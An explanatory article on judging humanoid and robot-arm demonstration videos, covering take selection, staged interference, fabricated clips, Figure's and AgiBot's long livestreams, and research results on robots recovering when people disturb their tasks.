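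Hurst and Levine both have companies that compete for the same investors as the makers of viral videos, so they stand to benefit from doubts about robot acrobatics. Their advice is still good, and it applies to their own companies' videos too. Patel's checks are the easiest for viewers to use, but they can't reveal the number of takes. A robot acting autonomously in a new room, shown at normal speed, may still have failed in the previous 19 takes. Only Levine's remedy deals with this, and it requires the company to count its attempts.

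### What one success proves

A defender of the videos could object that this arithmetic is irrelevant to their purpose. If nobody knew whether a robot could do something at all, one genuine success shows that it can, however many failures came before it. Raibert seems to see the videos this way, since he called them "an aspirational target for what the robots do".

A robot that can't do the task has no chance of success on any take (p = 0), so it won't produce a good clip in 20 takes or in 20,000. Suppose an engineer thought it 80% likely that no existing robot could retrieve a box that somebody had knocked away. A single authentic clip of a robot doing so should reduce that to zero, however many takes were filmed. A clip is most valuable when the feat is new. Once several robots have done it, another clip adds little, and how often they succeed becomes the interesting question.

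A robot can appear to handle interference by luck. An arm that only plays back a fixed movement might have a 5% chance of closing its gripper on a box that somebody has slid to a random spot. In 20 takes, it would have a 64% chance of at least one lucky grasp. A clip of that grasp would show that the arm once grasped a moved box, but not that it can follow one. A long chain of correct actions is much less likely to happen by luck.

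The Rubik's Cube hand could not have succeeded by luck, because finishing a hard scramble takes dozens of correct turns and flips. In July 2018, OpenAI's robot could only manipulate a plain block. The hand had been on the market for about 15 years, so two full sequences in ten trials were enough to show that the old hardware could do the task and had needed better software.

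## Who chose the room, the objects and the interference

OpenAI's researchers decided which fingers of the robot hand to tie together and when to poke it. Companies that film people interfering with robots usually make all these choices themselves, including the floor, the lighting and who does the shoving. A clip can therefore be a genuine first take of a robot acting autonomously and still show a much easier test than viewers assume.

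### The room

The floor matters most when a robot has to step to stay upright. In the pendulum model, the force on the foot points towards the centre of mass, so the foot pushes sideways as well as down. It slips if the floor's friction coefficient is lower than this ratio:

grip needed = horizontal distance from foot to centre of mass / height of centre of mass

If somebody gives the 80 kg robot from the earlier table a shove of 40 N·s, and the robot gets a foot to the capture point 0.3 seconds later, the foot lands about 23 cm ahead of the centre of mass. The centre of mass is 90 cm high, so the robot needs a coefficient of friction of about 0.26 to avoid slipping. Dry rubber on concrete usually offers more than 0.6, but a soapy tile may offer less than 0.2, so a robot that stays upright in a laboratory could fall after the same shove in a kitchen.

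A robot that is pushed may have to step to keep its balance, so it needs clear floor around it. A line taped on the floor protects bystanders, but it also keeps chairs and bags out of that space. A taut safety rope can carry some of the robot's weight or pull it upright, while a slack one does nothing until the robot falls.

Lighting affects any policy that works from camera images. Sunlight on a glossy box can hide its edges, and at dusk the box has a different colour in the image. In a studio, engineers can keep the lamps as they were when they recorded the training demonstrations.

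The objects and their layout may be just as familiar. Figure released a video of its humanoid at a dishwasher and called the task the most complex a humanoid had yet completed autonomously. Futurism replied that nobody yet knew how the robot would cope in a different and perhaps messier kitchen. Figure said the training included more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, but viewers can't tell from that total how much the robot practiced in the kitchen shown.

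Even 300 successes in a row in the same kitchen don't show how reliably the robot would work in other kitchens, especially since the company chose that one.

Journalist James Vincent describes an extreme case in Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025). He heard Nvidia's director of robotics use the term "blind gymnast phenomenon" for a robot that does perfect backflips but can't adapt to its surroundings. Kicking the robot during the routine would not reveal this limitation, because its balance software can correct for a kick without any information about the room.

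### The person with the stick

An employee who interferes with a robot may have watched it fall many times. He may know which side it is weakest on, which for the small robot Bolt was the front. He can also wait until both of the robot's feet are on the floor, which may be why Digit stayed upright after some of the hits. If the team has trained the robot on certain recoveries, or put markers on one side of a box, he probably knows that too.

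The person interfering also decides when to stop. Atlas picked up its box, and SpotMini got through the door, only after the men with the hockey sticks had stopped. If the men had continued, the robots might never have finished. Viewers can't tell whether the men stopped because the test was over or because the robot was about to fail.

None of this requires dishonesty. An engineer who must repair the robot has good reason to hold back, and after a few rehearsals he may, without realizing it, settle into a rhythm the robot handles well. A company could avoid much of the problem by choosing the direction and timing of each push at random before filming. It could also give the stick to someone who has never seen the robot move.

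### The same box, moved differently

Suppose a robot reaches for a box on a table and will close its hands two seconds after it starts. Like Atlas at normal speed, it carries out 0.8 seconds of movement before it uses new images. A man slides the box 20 cm further away, in full view of the cameras.

If he does this at the start of the reach, new images arrive at least 1.2 seconds before the hands close, and the robot only has to reach a little further. If he waits until the hands are about to close, the images may come too late. Let t be the time between the slide and the closing of the hands. If t is less than 0.8 seconds and he doesn't know when the robot takes its images, the chance that new ones arrive in time is:

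t / 0.8 seconds

The table assumes that the robot always succeeds if the images arrive in time and otherwise grasps at nothing. It leaves out computing time, which would make the late moves even harder to handle.

| What the man does | Chance that the first grasp succeeds |
|---|---|
| Slides the box 20 cm, one second before the hands close | 100% |
| Slides it 20 cm, 0.4 seconds before | 50% |
| Slides it 20 cm, 0.1 seconds before | 12.5% |
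| Puts it on the floor behind the robot as the reach begins | 0%, because the robot must first search for it |

The box moves the same distance in the first three rows, and the timing differs by less than a second. An employee who always moved the box early could publish every take and truthfully report a 100% success rate, but always moving it at the last moment would make the same robot look incapable of the task.

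How difficult a move looks is a poor guide to how difficult it is for the robot. Sliding the box 20 cm while the robot has its back turned seems sneakier than doing it in plain sight, but it may be the easiest version to handle, because the robot then starts its reach with the box already in its new place.

### Brooks's door

Rodney Brooks, the iRobot founder, proposed a test that would take these choices away from the company. In 2018, after the first SpotMini door video, he said he would be impressed when an outsider could take the robots "in a truck to a location of their choice", turn them on and command them to go through a door. He suspected that this was "many, many years away", as Crowe reported. The test involves no interference, so Brooks doubted that the robots could get through an unfamiliar door even with nobody in the way.

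Boston Dynamics has arguably sold such a robot since 2021, when it began selling Spot's arm. A customer can drive Spot to a building of their choice and use its door command. But the customer still has to position the robot and mark the handle and hinge, and the door must be within the manual's limits. If Brooks's "command" allows that much help, he was too pessimistic. Even so, a manual only describes what the robot is supposed to do, and can't replace a record of what happened at each door chosen by outsiders.

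In the closest recent test, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household chores for robots, including getting through doors, and expected them to take years. He required the robot to work autonomously, take no more than ten times as long as he did, and be filmed in real time without cuts. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 challenges within three months, according to Briefly's *Why humanoid robots are learning everyday tasks faster than expected*. They included a self-closing door with a lever handle, described in eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*.

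This is good evidence of rapid progress on tasks the company did not invent. It falls short of Brooks's test because Physical Intelligence filmed the attempts itself, so an outsider chose the task but not the place or the operator. Holson's rules also require only one success, not a success rate. In a follow-up post in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson listed pushing open a self-closing door as still unclaimed.

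Holson told Scientific American that he now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15. He also warned that turning a laboratory video into a product takes a long time. Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Brooks presented a rule of thumb for this delay in a talk subtitled "Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient". He wrote in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025) that after a laboratory demonstration, a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement before it works 99.9% of the time. Counting from SpotMini's door demonstration, that would be 2028 at the earliest. Brooks bases the rule on his long experience, not on measurements.

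In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Rodney Brooks complained in July 2026 of "humanoid theater", in which the supposed homes are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody around. He wrote that no laboratory had yet demonstrated a robot that could find its way around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He had made a similar complaint in 2011, when Xconomy's *Rodney Brooks at NVCA* reported that he called Honda's humanoid a "wind-up toy" and pointed to what happens when its environment changes slightly.

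Brooks co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, so he knows homes well. He also has a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial interest in doubts about humanoids. Some of his claims are too sweeping. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, wrote that humanoids can't get up after a fall without human help, but within months EngineAI released footage of PM01 getting up. His remark about film sets is easier to check, because anyone can look for clutter and people in a video.

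A more public test may be coming. The newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* announced plans for a range of humanoid challenges involving NIST, the American standards institute, at a conference in Santa Clara, California, on 6 to 9 December 2026.

### When outsiders interfere

Vincent got closer than most reporters to interfering freely with a humanoid. While researching an article for Harper's Magazine, he visited the American company Apptronik and tried to kick its robot Apollo. The staff wouldn't let him and gave him a broom handle with foam taped to the end. He prodded the robot cautiously until they told him he could push harder, then thrust the handle into its chest. Apollo staggered backwards, swung its arms forward, regained its balance and walked back to stand in front of him.

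This is better evidence than a clip of an employee doing the same, because Vincent chose the moment and had no reason to protect the company from embarrassment. The foam probably did not make the test much easier, since padding reduces the peak force of a push much more than its impulse. The staff still chose the tool and the room, and they knew roughly how much force the robot could take. Science Friday gives no measurement of the push, and Apollo had no task to resume after it.

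An outsider's test can also mislead by making a robot look less capable than it is. In November 2025, The Star (2025) retold a Daily Mail report about the YouTuber Cody Detwiller (WhistlinDiesel), who had an $80,000 Unitree G1 try to cook his lunch. The robot lost control of the pan, flung the food on the floor, slipped in it and collapsed. The slippery floor was a fair disturbance, since cooks spill food. But a YouTuber benefits from a spectacular failure as much as a company does from a success, and he can choose a task the robot hasn't been trained to do. The clip shows that this G1 could not cook that lunch, but it is little evidence of how the robot would do at work it had practised.

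Letting visitors move a cup or snatch a box would be more informative than letting them push a robot, but only if the robot is handling objects by itself. If it is teleoperated, the visitors are testing the operator. In his January scorecard, Brooks claimed that the humanoid companies' in-person demonstrations of manipulation are all teleoperated, even though their videos show robots working without an operator. It is hard to verify that this is true of every demonstration.

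### Staging and fabrication

A staged video shows something a robot really did under conditions the company arranged, while a fabricated video shows something the robot did not do, and there may be no robot at all. A speaker in HRI Podcast's *Where Are The Robots We Were Promised* (2024) made this distinction about Boston Dynamics' dancing and parkour videos. He stressed that the footage was not computer-generated and that the robot "actually did it", but in an "extremely controlled environment". A moment later he blurred the distinction by calling the result "not real".

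In June 2026, Qualia, a small robotics software company, posted a video of a humanoid walking into a kitchen and washing dishes with lifelike movements. In the caption, the company promised models that put a robot to work "on the floor, not in a demo". When viewers asked whether the video was real, the founder, Fabian Kerj, replied, "The humanoid is not a real robot." He said the company builds training infrastructure, not hardware, and added, "Got your attention tho", according to Futurism. He did not say in his reply how Qualia had made the footage.

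Another viral video showed two robot arms, built into bedside lamps, folding laundry. The video was computer-generated, as Landymore reported in *Viral Video of Robot Arms Folding Laundry Confirmed to Be CGI*, though its creator insisted that a real prototype existed. Even if it does, the video doesn't show what the prototype can do.

Such cases also make viewers suspicious of genuine footage. After people accused EngineAI of using computer graphics, the company released footage of another of its humanoids, the T800, in contact with its chief executive, Fox News reported. This was a sensible reply. Contact is hard to fake convincingly because the person's body and clothes have to move as the force would move them. But the footage still came from the company under suspicion, and it couldn't show that a video of a different robot was genuine.

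A reporter in the room can confirm that a robot exists and moves as shown, but that does not settle whether the demonstration was staged. Vincent could see that Apollo was real, but he could not know how it would have performed on a wet floor. Viewers who establish that a clip is not computer-generated still have to work out whether it was staged, which is harder.

### Why companies control the conditions

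Safety is a good reason for a company to choose the room and the person, and not to let passers-by kick its robot. When an 80 kg robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 75 cm, it releases as much energy as a 10 kg sack falling six metres. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks describes the problems still to solve before people can safely be near walking humanoids. Briefly's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* recounts that he had been "way too close" to a Digit when it fell. In Scientific American, Béchard quotes his advice to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

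The risk of damaging hardware is another reason. Detwiller could risk letting his robot collapse for a video, but a laboratory with one prototype may lose weeks of work if a leg breaks.

Controlling the conditions also makes a test repeatable. To find out whether new software improved a robot's balance, engineers have to keep the floor and the push the same, or they can't tell what caused the difference. Weng and colleagues pushed Digit with a ram for this reason, and they published the ram's settings, so readers know which shoves the results cover.

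Promotional videos could include their conditions too. A few more lines of caption would be enough to state whether the robot had practised in that room and with those objects, who interfered, and whether anyone had fixed the timing in advance. In its seven-sentence SpotMini caption, Boston Dynamics explained who drove the robot up to the door, but not whether the robot had ever opened a different one.

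## What a long uncut broadcast adds

A livestream makes it much harder for a company to publish only its best take. On 13 May 2026, Figure began broadcasting its Figure 03 humanoids as they sorted small packages at its headquarters in California. The robots had to find the barcode on each package and place the package on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. Figure planned to run the broadcast for eight hours but continued for about 200, until 21 May. The company counted 249,560 packages, or one every 2.9 seconds.

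The stream was a response to Scott Walter, who vets companies for a robotics investment fund and had written that humanoids would be of limited use until they could work a full eight-hour shift at human pace. Brett Adcock, the head of Figure, replied that his robots already did so every day and promised a livestream for the next day, according to the Bulgarian business site Money.bg.

### Several robots, one belt

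Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* describes one robot working while two others waited on their chargers. When its battery ran low after three or four hours, the working robot called for a replacement and walked off to charge. A 200-hour run therefore needed at least about 50 handovers, and no single robot worked for the full 200 hours. A fourth robot joined within the first two days, and if the four had shared the work equally, each would have worked about 50 hours.

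The robots ran a policy called Helix-02, which has three layers. The slowest works out what to do next, the middle layer turns camera images into target joint positions 200 times a second, and the fastest controls balance 1,000 times a second. All computing happens on board the robot, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). Figure had already published a one-hour video of the same task.

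Adcock said humans average about three seconds per package. In a contest between the robots and a human intern, the two sides nearly tied, at 12,924 packages to 12,732. This is good evidence that the robots had reached human speed at this task, but the totals don't measure how many packages either side placed correctly.

### What the stream rules out

Adcock announced the stream a day ahead, so Figure could not film 20 shifts and publish the best one. Figure also could not cut out a failure in a live broadcast, or speed up the footage for long, because the video would soon run ahead of the events it showed. The stream seems to have been live, because Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports that viewers nicknamed the robots Bob, Frank and Gary and that Figure then added name tags.

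Figure planned an eight-hour test, then extended it because it was going well, and could have stopped whenever it liked. If the line had broken down after 30 hours, the company could still have advertised 30 hours without a failure. If Adcock's robots really did this every day, Figure also had many practice runs that the public did not see.

The package counter is useful evidence that the robots' performance held up over the week. They handled 230 packages in the first ten minutes, or one every 2.6 seconds. VnEconomy's *Robot hình người tự phân loại 65.000 bưu kiện* reports a count of 65,300 after 52 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds. The robots handled the remaining 184,260 packages at that same average pace.

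Pauses may not show up in an average. At the pace of the first ten minutes, the whole job would have taken about 180 hours, which leaves up to 20 hours for handovers, slower work and stoppages.

### What counts as a failure

Adcock claimed "zero failures" after the first day. Human Progress quotes a report that the robots had no hardware failures during the whole run. That is a much narrower claim, because a robot with working hardware can still put a package down the wrong way.

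The robots on the stream did make such mistakes. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, pointed to packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and to one knocked off the conveyor. She was impressed by the length of the run but thought the robots still looked more like a "science project" than machines ready for real logistics work. Early in the broadcast, a robot let a carton through in the wrong orientation. TechRadar's reporter, who watched only part of the first shift, also noticed a couple of badly sorted packages (*Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight*).

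Figure did not disclose how often this happened, as The Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026) points out. Two days into the run, in an interview carried by The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), Adcock set a goal of 90% success when packages flip for barcode scanning. If he meant all packages, a run that met the goal would still have left about 25,000 the wrong way up. The number would be smaller if he meant only those that a robot has to turn over.

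Someone might count resets and replacements as well as mistakes with packages. Figure says that a robot that gets stuck triggers an automatic reset, and that one with a fault leaves for maintenance while another takes over, but it has not said how often either happened. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the choice of which events to count matters.

| What counts as a failure | Invented number in 200 hours | Average time between failures | Failures per package |
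|---|---|---|---|
| The line stops for two minutes | 1 | 200 hours | 1 in 249,560 |
| A robot leaves for maintenance | 5 | 40 hours | 1 in about 50,000 |
| A robot resets itself | 200 | 1 hour | 1 in about 1,250 |
| A robot misplaces a package | 2,500 | 4.8 minutes | 1 in about 100 |

All four rows could describe the same run. A company could truthfully advertise the top row while a sorting centre had to deal with the bottom one, because somebody must pick out every package that the scanner can't read. The replacements also make the line look more reliable than the individual robots are. If a robot broke down every 20 hours and a fresh one always took over within a minute, the run would include ten breakdowns but no two-minute stop.

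Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, took bets on how long the robots would run without failure, which required a stricter definition of failure than Adcock's. Polymarket Explorer's *How long will Figure's F.03 Robots Run Without Failure?* gives the rule that a failure begins when the package counter does not rise for two minutes. At their usual pace, the robots would handle about 41 packages in that time. The rule doesn't penalize misplaced packages.

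Orrery's *The market moved* reports that about five days into the run, a bet that the robots would last between 100 and 200 hours cost 99 cents and paid one dollar if it won. Traders were therefore almost certain that either the line had already stopped for two minutes or Figure would end the run before 200 hours. This is weak evidence of a stop, because people had traded only about $16,000 on that outcome and the price doesn't show why they bet on it.

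Even if Figure is right that nothing it regards as a failure occurred in the 200 hours, the line could still fail as often as once every 67 hours on average, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. In a warehouse that runs around the clock, that would mean two or three failures a week.

### The accusations of teleoperation

Some viewers suspected that people were controlling the robots remotely. Their main evidence was that one robot seemed to touch its head, as if an operator were adjusting a headset. Adcock replied that there was "absolutely no teleoperation into this". He said that a robot turning left to fetch packages lifts its left hand out of the way, and that viewers would see this "every single time".

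Anyone with a recording of the stream can check whether the hand goes up at nearly every left turn. If it does, the gesture probably comes from the policy, since an operator would be unlikely to adjust a headset at each one. The gesture would then no longer be evidence of teleoperation, but this would not prove that nobody helped.

Steering the robots throughout would have been difficult, because operators would have had to work in shifts for eight days and place a package every 2.9 seconds. Helping for a few seconds when a robot got stuck would have been much easier, and viewers could have mistaken it for an automatic reset. The onboard computing does not rule out such help, because the robots were connected to a network to coordinate their work.

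Figure wants to sell robots and investors had valued it at $39 billion, so TechRadar was too generous in dismissing the suspicions partly because the company "has no reason to lie". Del Rey (2025) had already reported in Fortune that Adcock's claims about Figure's work at BMW differed from the carmaker's own account.

No independent inspector is known to have checked the run. Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, stresses that the results come from Figure's own livestream, not an audit. A simple check would have been for an outsider to disconnect the working robot from every network for an hour. If Helix-02 runs entirely on board, the robot should have kept sorting. Without such a check, Adcock's denial is plausible but unconfirmed.

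### What interference would have added

None of the coverage reports that anyone pushed a robot, took a package from its hands or blocked the belt. The run therefore measured endurance under ordinary disturbances, such as packages arriving at different angles and batteries running down. When the belt ran empty, a robot bent towards the piles beside it and fetched more packages.

Even the packages may have been less varied than the total suggests. An investor, Jesse Coors-Blankenship, told Business Insider that the conveyor was a large loop carrying the same packages round repeatedly, and he called the exercise a reliability test. If the loop held 500 packages, each would have gone round about 500 times, and viewers would have learned little about how the robots handle other packages.

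A long run is also an inefficient way to observe rare disturbances. Something that happens once every 200 hours on average, such as a worker bumping into the robot, has a 37% chance of not happening in a 200-hour run. If it does happen, it will probably be only once or twice. Deliberate interference can produce enough cases to measure.

Suppose Figure had let an outsider interfere once an hour, at random moments and without warning, by sliding a package away or taking it out of the robot's hand. At 30 seconds each, 200 interruptions would have taken up less than two hours of work time. If the robots had recovered every time, a failure rate above about 1.5% for that kind of interference would have been unlikely. If they had recovered 180 times, the Wilson interval for their success rate would have run from 85% to 93%.

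Random timing would also have tested the difficult moments. If a robot's hand is closing on a package for 0.3 seconds of each 2.9-second cycle, about 10% of random interruptions, or roughly 20 out of 200, would happen during the grasp. And without a warning, a company that relied on secret operators would have had to keep them alert for the entire run.

### Later broadcasts

In July 2026, the Chinese company AgiBot broadcast its G2 robots at work in a tablet factory for six days. They handled about 17,000 tablets with a success rate of 99.99%, according to CNN Indonesia's *Disiarkan Live Streaming, Robot Humanoid Rakit 17 Ribu Tablet!* (2026). If the rate is per tablet, that means about two failures. Unlike Figure's headquarters, this was a real production site, but again there is no report of interference.

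AgiBot's next long broadcast did include some. From 10 a.m. on 2 November, six G2 robots worked for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store that was open to customers. AgiBot presented the shift as a probation period and streamed it without cuts, according to 凤凰网's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026).

Invited testers played difficult customers. They mixed up bottles of regular and sugar-free cola, then asked for a sugar-free one. They also scrambled a shelf of chewing gum. When they stood in the aisle or put a box in the way, the robots stopped and then went around, according to 世界新聞網's *6機器人便利店打工 煮咖啡、理貨都行 200萬人在線「監工」*. Somebody also shook a container while a robot was trying to pick food out of it, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026).

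This comes closer to a test of robustness than Figure's stream because the testers worked in an open shop rather than at the belt of a company laboratory, and they interfered with the task itself. But AgiBot invited the testers, and the coverage doesn't say how often they interfered or how often the robots coped, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

AgiBot counted 1,730 completed tasks, or one every five minutes per robot. About 40% of them were greetings. Here too the result depends on what counts as a failure. 东方财富网's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026) describes a robot that dropped a piece of cake because its grip was wrong, then adjusted its gripper and tried again. The Chinese outlet Ziniu News argued that a slip is not a failure if the robot corrects it. That is reasonable if the customer is willing to wait, but the shop still loses any cake that lands on the floor.

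It is unclear how much human help the robots received. TechSpot notes that the report of 24 hours of continuous operation doesn't specify whether individual robots needed assistance, maintenance or charging breaks. Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026) describes the event mainly as advertising and adds that AgiBot did not disclose how many people worked behind the scenes.

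Two of the six robots failed their probation, and neither failure seems to have involved the testers. One robot fell behind on restocking the shelves. The other, a night-shift cleaning robot, came across a full rubbish bin, left its route and went out of the shop. A full bin is a very ordinary disturbance in a convenience store. AgiBot deserves credit for reporting these failures, which a short clip of robots avoiding a box would not have shown.

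## What happens when every attempt is counted

The testers in AgiBot's convenience store interfered with the robots' work, but nobody published the robots' success rate. OpenAI also left the plush giraffe out of its counts. Other researchers have since interfered with robots in similar ways and published success rates.

### Three experiments on real robots

In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms on eight tasks. For each task, a policy first learned to copy a teleoperator's demonstrations, then improved by reinforcement learning on the real robot, usually with a person pressing a key to reward each success. When nobody interfered, the trained robots succeeded in all 1,000 attempts the researchers counted.

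A person then interfered with four of the eight tasks, and the policies got no extra training for this. While two arms folded a crumpled towel, the person pulled it or dragged it sideways. While a robot hand unscrewed a nut from a bolt, the person turned it the other way for up to four seconds. The person kept dragging a T-shaped block off course as an arm pushed it into a slot only 3 mm wider on each side, and dragged, pushed and tapped a cardboard box during folding.

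The second experiment, from *Beyond Action Residuals* (Yu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), used a method called ZPRL. The researchers trained a policy on 82 to 150 demonstrations of each of four tasks, then froze it. A small second network learned by trial and error to adjust the policy's internal summary of what the robot senses, which changes the movements the policy chooses. In the interference test, the robot made ten attempts at each task, and a person disturbed the object after the robot had started.

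In the third experiment, reported in *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed a two-armed robot a single video of a person doing a task the robot had never practised. The robot then tried the task without further training and succeeded 62% of the time on average. When a person moved an object while the robot was working, the success rate fell by "9%". The paper evidently means percentage points, since it elsewhere describes 56% as 6% below 62%, so the success rate with interference was about 53%.

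| Experiment | Task | What the person did | Success without interference | Success with interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Folding a towel | Pulled or dragged it as the grippers took hold | 100% | 90% |
| Lei and colleagues | Folding a towel | Pulled or dragged it before the folds | 100% | 90% |
| Lei and colleagues | Unscrewing a nut | Turned it the other way | 100% | 100% |
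| Lei and colleagues | Pushing a block into a slot | Dragged the block, several times | 100% | 100% |
| Lei and colleagues | Folding a cardboard box | Dragged, pushed and tapped it | 100% | 100% |
| Yu and colleagues | Placing half an orange on a juicer | Disturbed the object | No separate test | 7 of 10 |
| Yu and colleagues | Flipping a model egg in a pan | Disturbed the object | No separate test | 8 of 10 |
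| Yu and colleagues | Opening a latched box | Disturbed the object | No separate test | 6 of 10 |
| Yu and colleagues | Putting banknotes into a wallet | Disturbed the object | 77.5%, during training | 5 of 10 |
| Chen and colleagues | Unfamiliar tasks, on average | Moved an object | 62% | 53% |

Every success rate under disturbance in the table is at least 50%. Robots can therefore recover from this kind of interference much more often than they would by luck, and in a range of tasks. A robot that succeeds in 10% of takes can easily produce one good clip, but it would succeed in at least five of ten counted attempts only about once in 600 such tests.

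### How much the interference cost

Lei and colleagues report an average of 96.0% under interference, against 100% without it. The towel task counts twice in that average because its two moments of interference have separate rows. Weighting each task equally would give 97.5%.

Chen and colleagues' nine-point drop is larger than it seems, because the robot succeeded only 62% of the time to begin with. It lost about one in seven of its successes. With the banknotes, the fall from 77.5% to 50% removed more than a third of the successes.

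The banknote comparison is rough because the 77.5% undisturbed success rate comes from the end of training, when the policy's movements still included random variations. The disturbed attempts had no such variations. The undisturbed rate might have been higher without them, so the interference may have lowered success by more than 27.5 percentage points. For their other three tasks, Yu and colleagues also measured undisturbed success only during training.

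Ordinary changes sometimes lowered a robot's success rate more than a person's interference did. The robot pushing a T-shaped block into its slot succeeded every time while somebody dragged the block about, but only 80% of the time when there were other objects on the table. The banknote robot succeeded in five of ten attempts with a person interfering and in four of ten with distracting objects nearby. In the egg task, switching to a real egg lowered the success rate more than interference did. The robot had practised on a rigid model, and its success rate fell to 50% with a real egg, which is much softer. Sliding the spatula a few centimetres under the egg had been enough for the model but no longer worked reliably.

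Chen and colleagues found the opposite. Their robot lost one point when the lighting changed, four with unfamiliar objects, six in a different scene, and nine when a person moved an object. So a person is not always the hardest disturbance for a robot to handle. A shop or kitchen owner might learn more from seeing a robot work at a cluttered table than from a video of someone dragging a block away from the same robot, even though the video looks like a severe test.

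### A new position or a bad moment

When somebody moves a cup while a robot is reaching for it, the robot may fail because the cup is in a new place or because the robot is already moving towards the old one. To tell these causes apart, testers need a third condition, in which the cup is in the new place from the start.

In an invented example, a robot grasps a cup in 80% of attempts when the cup is in its usual place, 74% when it starts in a new place, and 66% when somebody moves it to the new place during the reach. The new place lowers the success rate by six percentage points, and moving the cup during the reach lowers it by another eight. Without the test in which the cup starts in the new place, the testers would know only that the interference lowered the rate by 14 points.

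Engineers would need different remedies for the two groups. More varied starting positions in training would help with the six points. For the other eight, the policy may need to process new camera images more often, or to be trained from awkward postures in mid-reach.

None of the three experiments includes an exact version of the middle condition, so its results can only be guessed from their set-ups. In the slot task, the T-shaped block could start anywhere in an area of 55 by 60 cm. If somebody drags it 10 cm, it will usually end up somewhere it could have started, so the new position should barely affect the robot's chance of success. The timing of the move probably mattered little too, because this policy predicted one action at a time instead of an action chunk, so the robot could respond almost immediately. The policy's 100% success rate is therefore less surprising than it looks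 on film.

Chen and colleagues also varied the starting positions between attempts. If the person left the object within the usual range, the timing probably accounted for most of the nine points.

Their robot continually estimates how far it has got through the task shown in the video. It uses this estimate to predict what its cameras should see next, then works out the movements that would produce that view. Suppose the video shows somebody putting a block into a bowl, and a person takes the block out after the robot has put it in. The estimate should then drop back to an earlier point in the video, and the robot should repeat the step.

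Chen and colleagues take the modest loss as evidence that the robot kept track of its progress even after interference. This is plausible, since its progress estimates on unfamiliar tasks were off by an average of only 1.3% of the task's length. But that average covers whole runs, and the seconds just after somebody moves an object are a small part of each run, so the robot could be badly wrong then without changing the average much.

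The latched box comes closest to having all three conditions. The robot opened it in seven of ten attempts when it started 2 cm or 10 degrees outside the usual range, and in six when a person disturbed it. The difference is a single attempt, and the person may not have moved the box by the same amount, so the results are only weak evidence that the timing hardly mattered.

The egg result also suggests that delay is not the whole explanation. That robot moved for 1.6 seconds between one look at the pan and the next, compared with about 0.5 seconds for the orange and 1.2 seconds for the banknotes. If delay were the main problem, the egg robot should have failed most often, but it had the highest success rate of the four. The person may have moved the egg early enough for the robot to respond.

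### What the robots had practised

Yu and colleagues attribute the poor result with the banknotes to the demonstrations, which contained few examples of fixing notes that bend or slip out of line when somebody disturbs them. The second network can't fill this gap, because it only changes how the robot uses movements the frozen policy has already learned. The robot would need demonstrations of flattening a bent note before it could flatten one. The first versions of the Atlas policy had the same limitation with dropped parts.

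The explanation is reasonable, but nobody tested it by adding such demonstrations and repeating the interference. The task was also hard because the notes are thin, the wallet's pocket is narrow, and the cameras can't always see both. After 100 demonstrations, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time with nobody interfering, and it needed 949 more attempts, over 12.5 hours, to reach 77.5%. So the robot may have done badly under interference because its training didn't cover enough situations, because the task leaves little room for error, or both.

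Lei and colleagues' robots had practised a great deal. The box-folding robot learned from 200 demonstrations and then from nearly 800 attempts of its own. Nobody interfered during this training, but the robot's clumsy early attempts must have left the cardboard in many odd positions. When a person later dragged the cardboard askew, it may have looked much like one of those positions.

Lei and colleagues conclude that the control learned through their method enables the robots to recover. Their figures don't establish this, because they report success rates under interference only for the fully trained policies. A policy that had only copied the demonstrations folded the box in 48% of attempts without interference. If it had also managed about 48% with interference, the later training would have improved the robot's box folding but not its ability to cope with interference. Yu and colleagues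 also tested interference only on their final policies, so their results have the same gap.

Chen and colleagues have the best evidence on recovery in tasks a robot has never practised. Their robot had learned from 193,462 recorded robot movements in 229 other tasks, but it knew each test task only from one video. It still finished about half of its attempts when somebody moved an object. A robot can therefore sometimes recover without demonstrations of recovery in that task. Practising the task doesn't guarantee a better result. Lei and colleagues' robots, which had made hundreds of attempts at their own tasks, did far better, but the banknote robot had made 949 attempts and still succeeded in only five of ten disturbed ones.

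### How far ten attempts go

Ten attempts are enough to distinguish a robot that can recover from one that practically can't, but too few for finer comparisons. Eight successes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94%, and five out of ten give 24% to 76%. Even if the egg robot and the banknote robot coped equally well with interference, they would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The order of Yu and colleagues' four tasks may therefore be partly or entirely due to chance.

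The drop with the banknotes is somewhat stronger evidence. If 77.5% means 31 successes in 40 attempts, and interference had no effect, the disturbed attempts would still come out this much worse about 9% of the time. Most people would accept without this data that pulling banknotes about makes them harder to put into a wallet, but the ten attempts give little information about how much harder.

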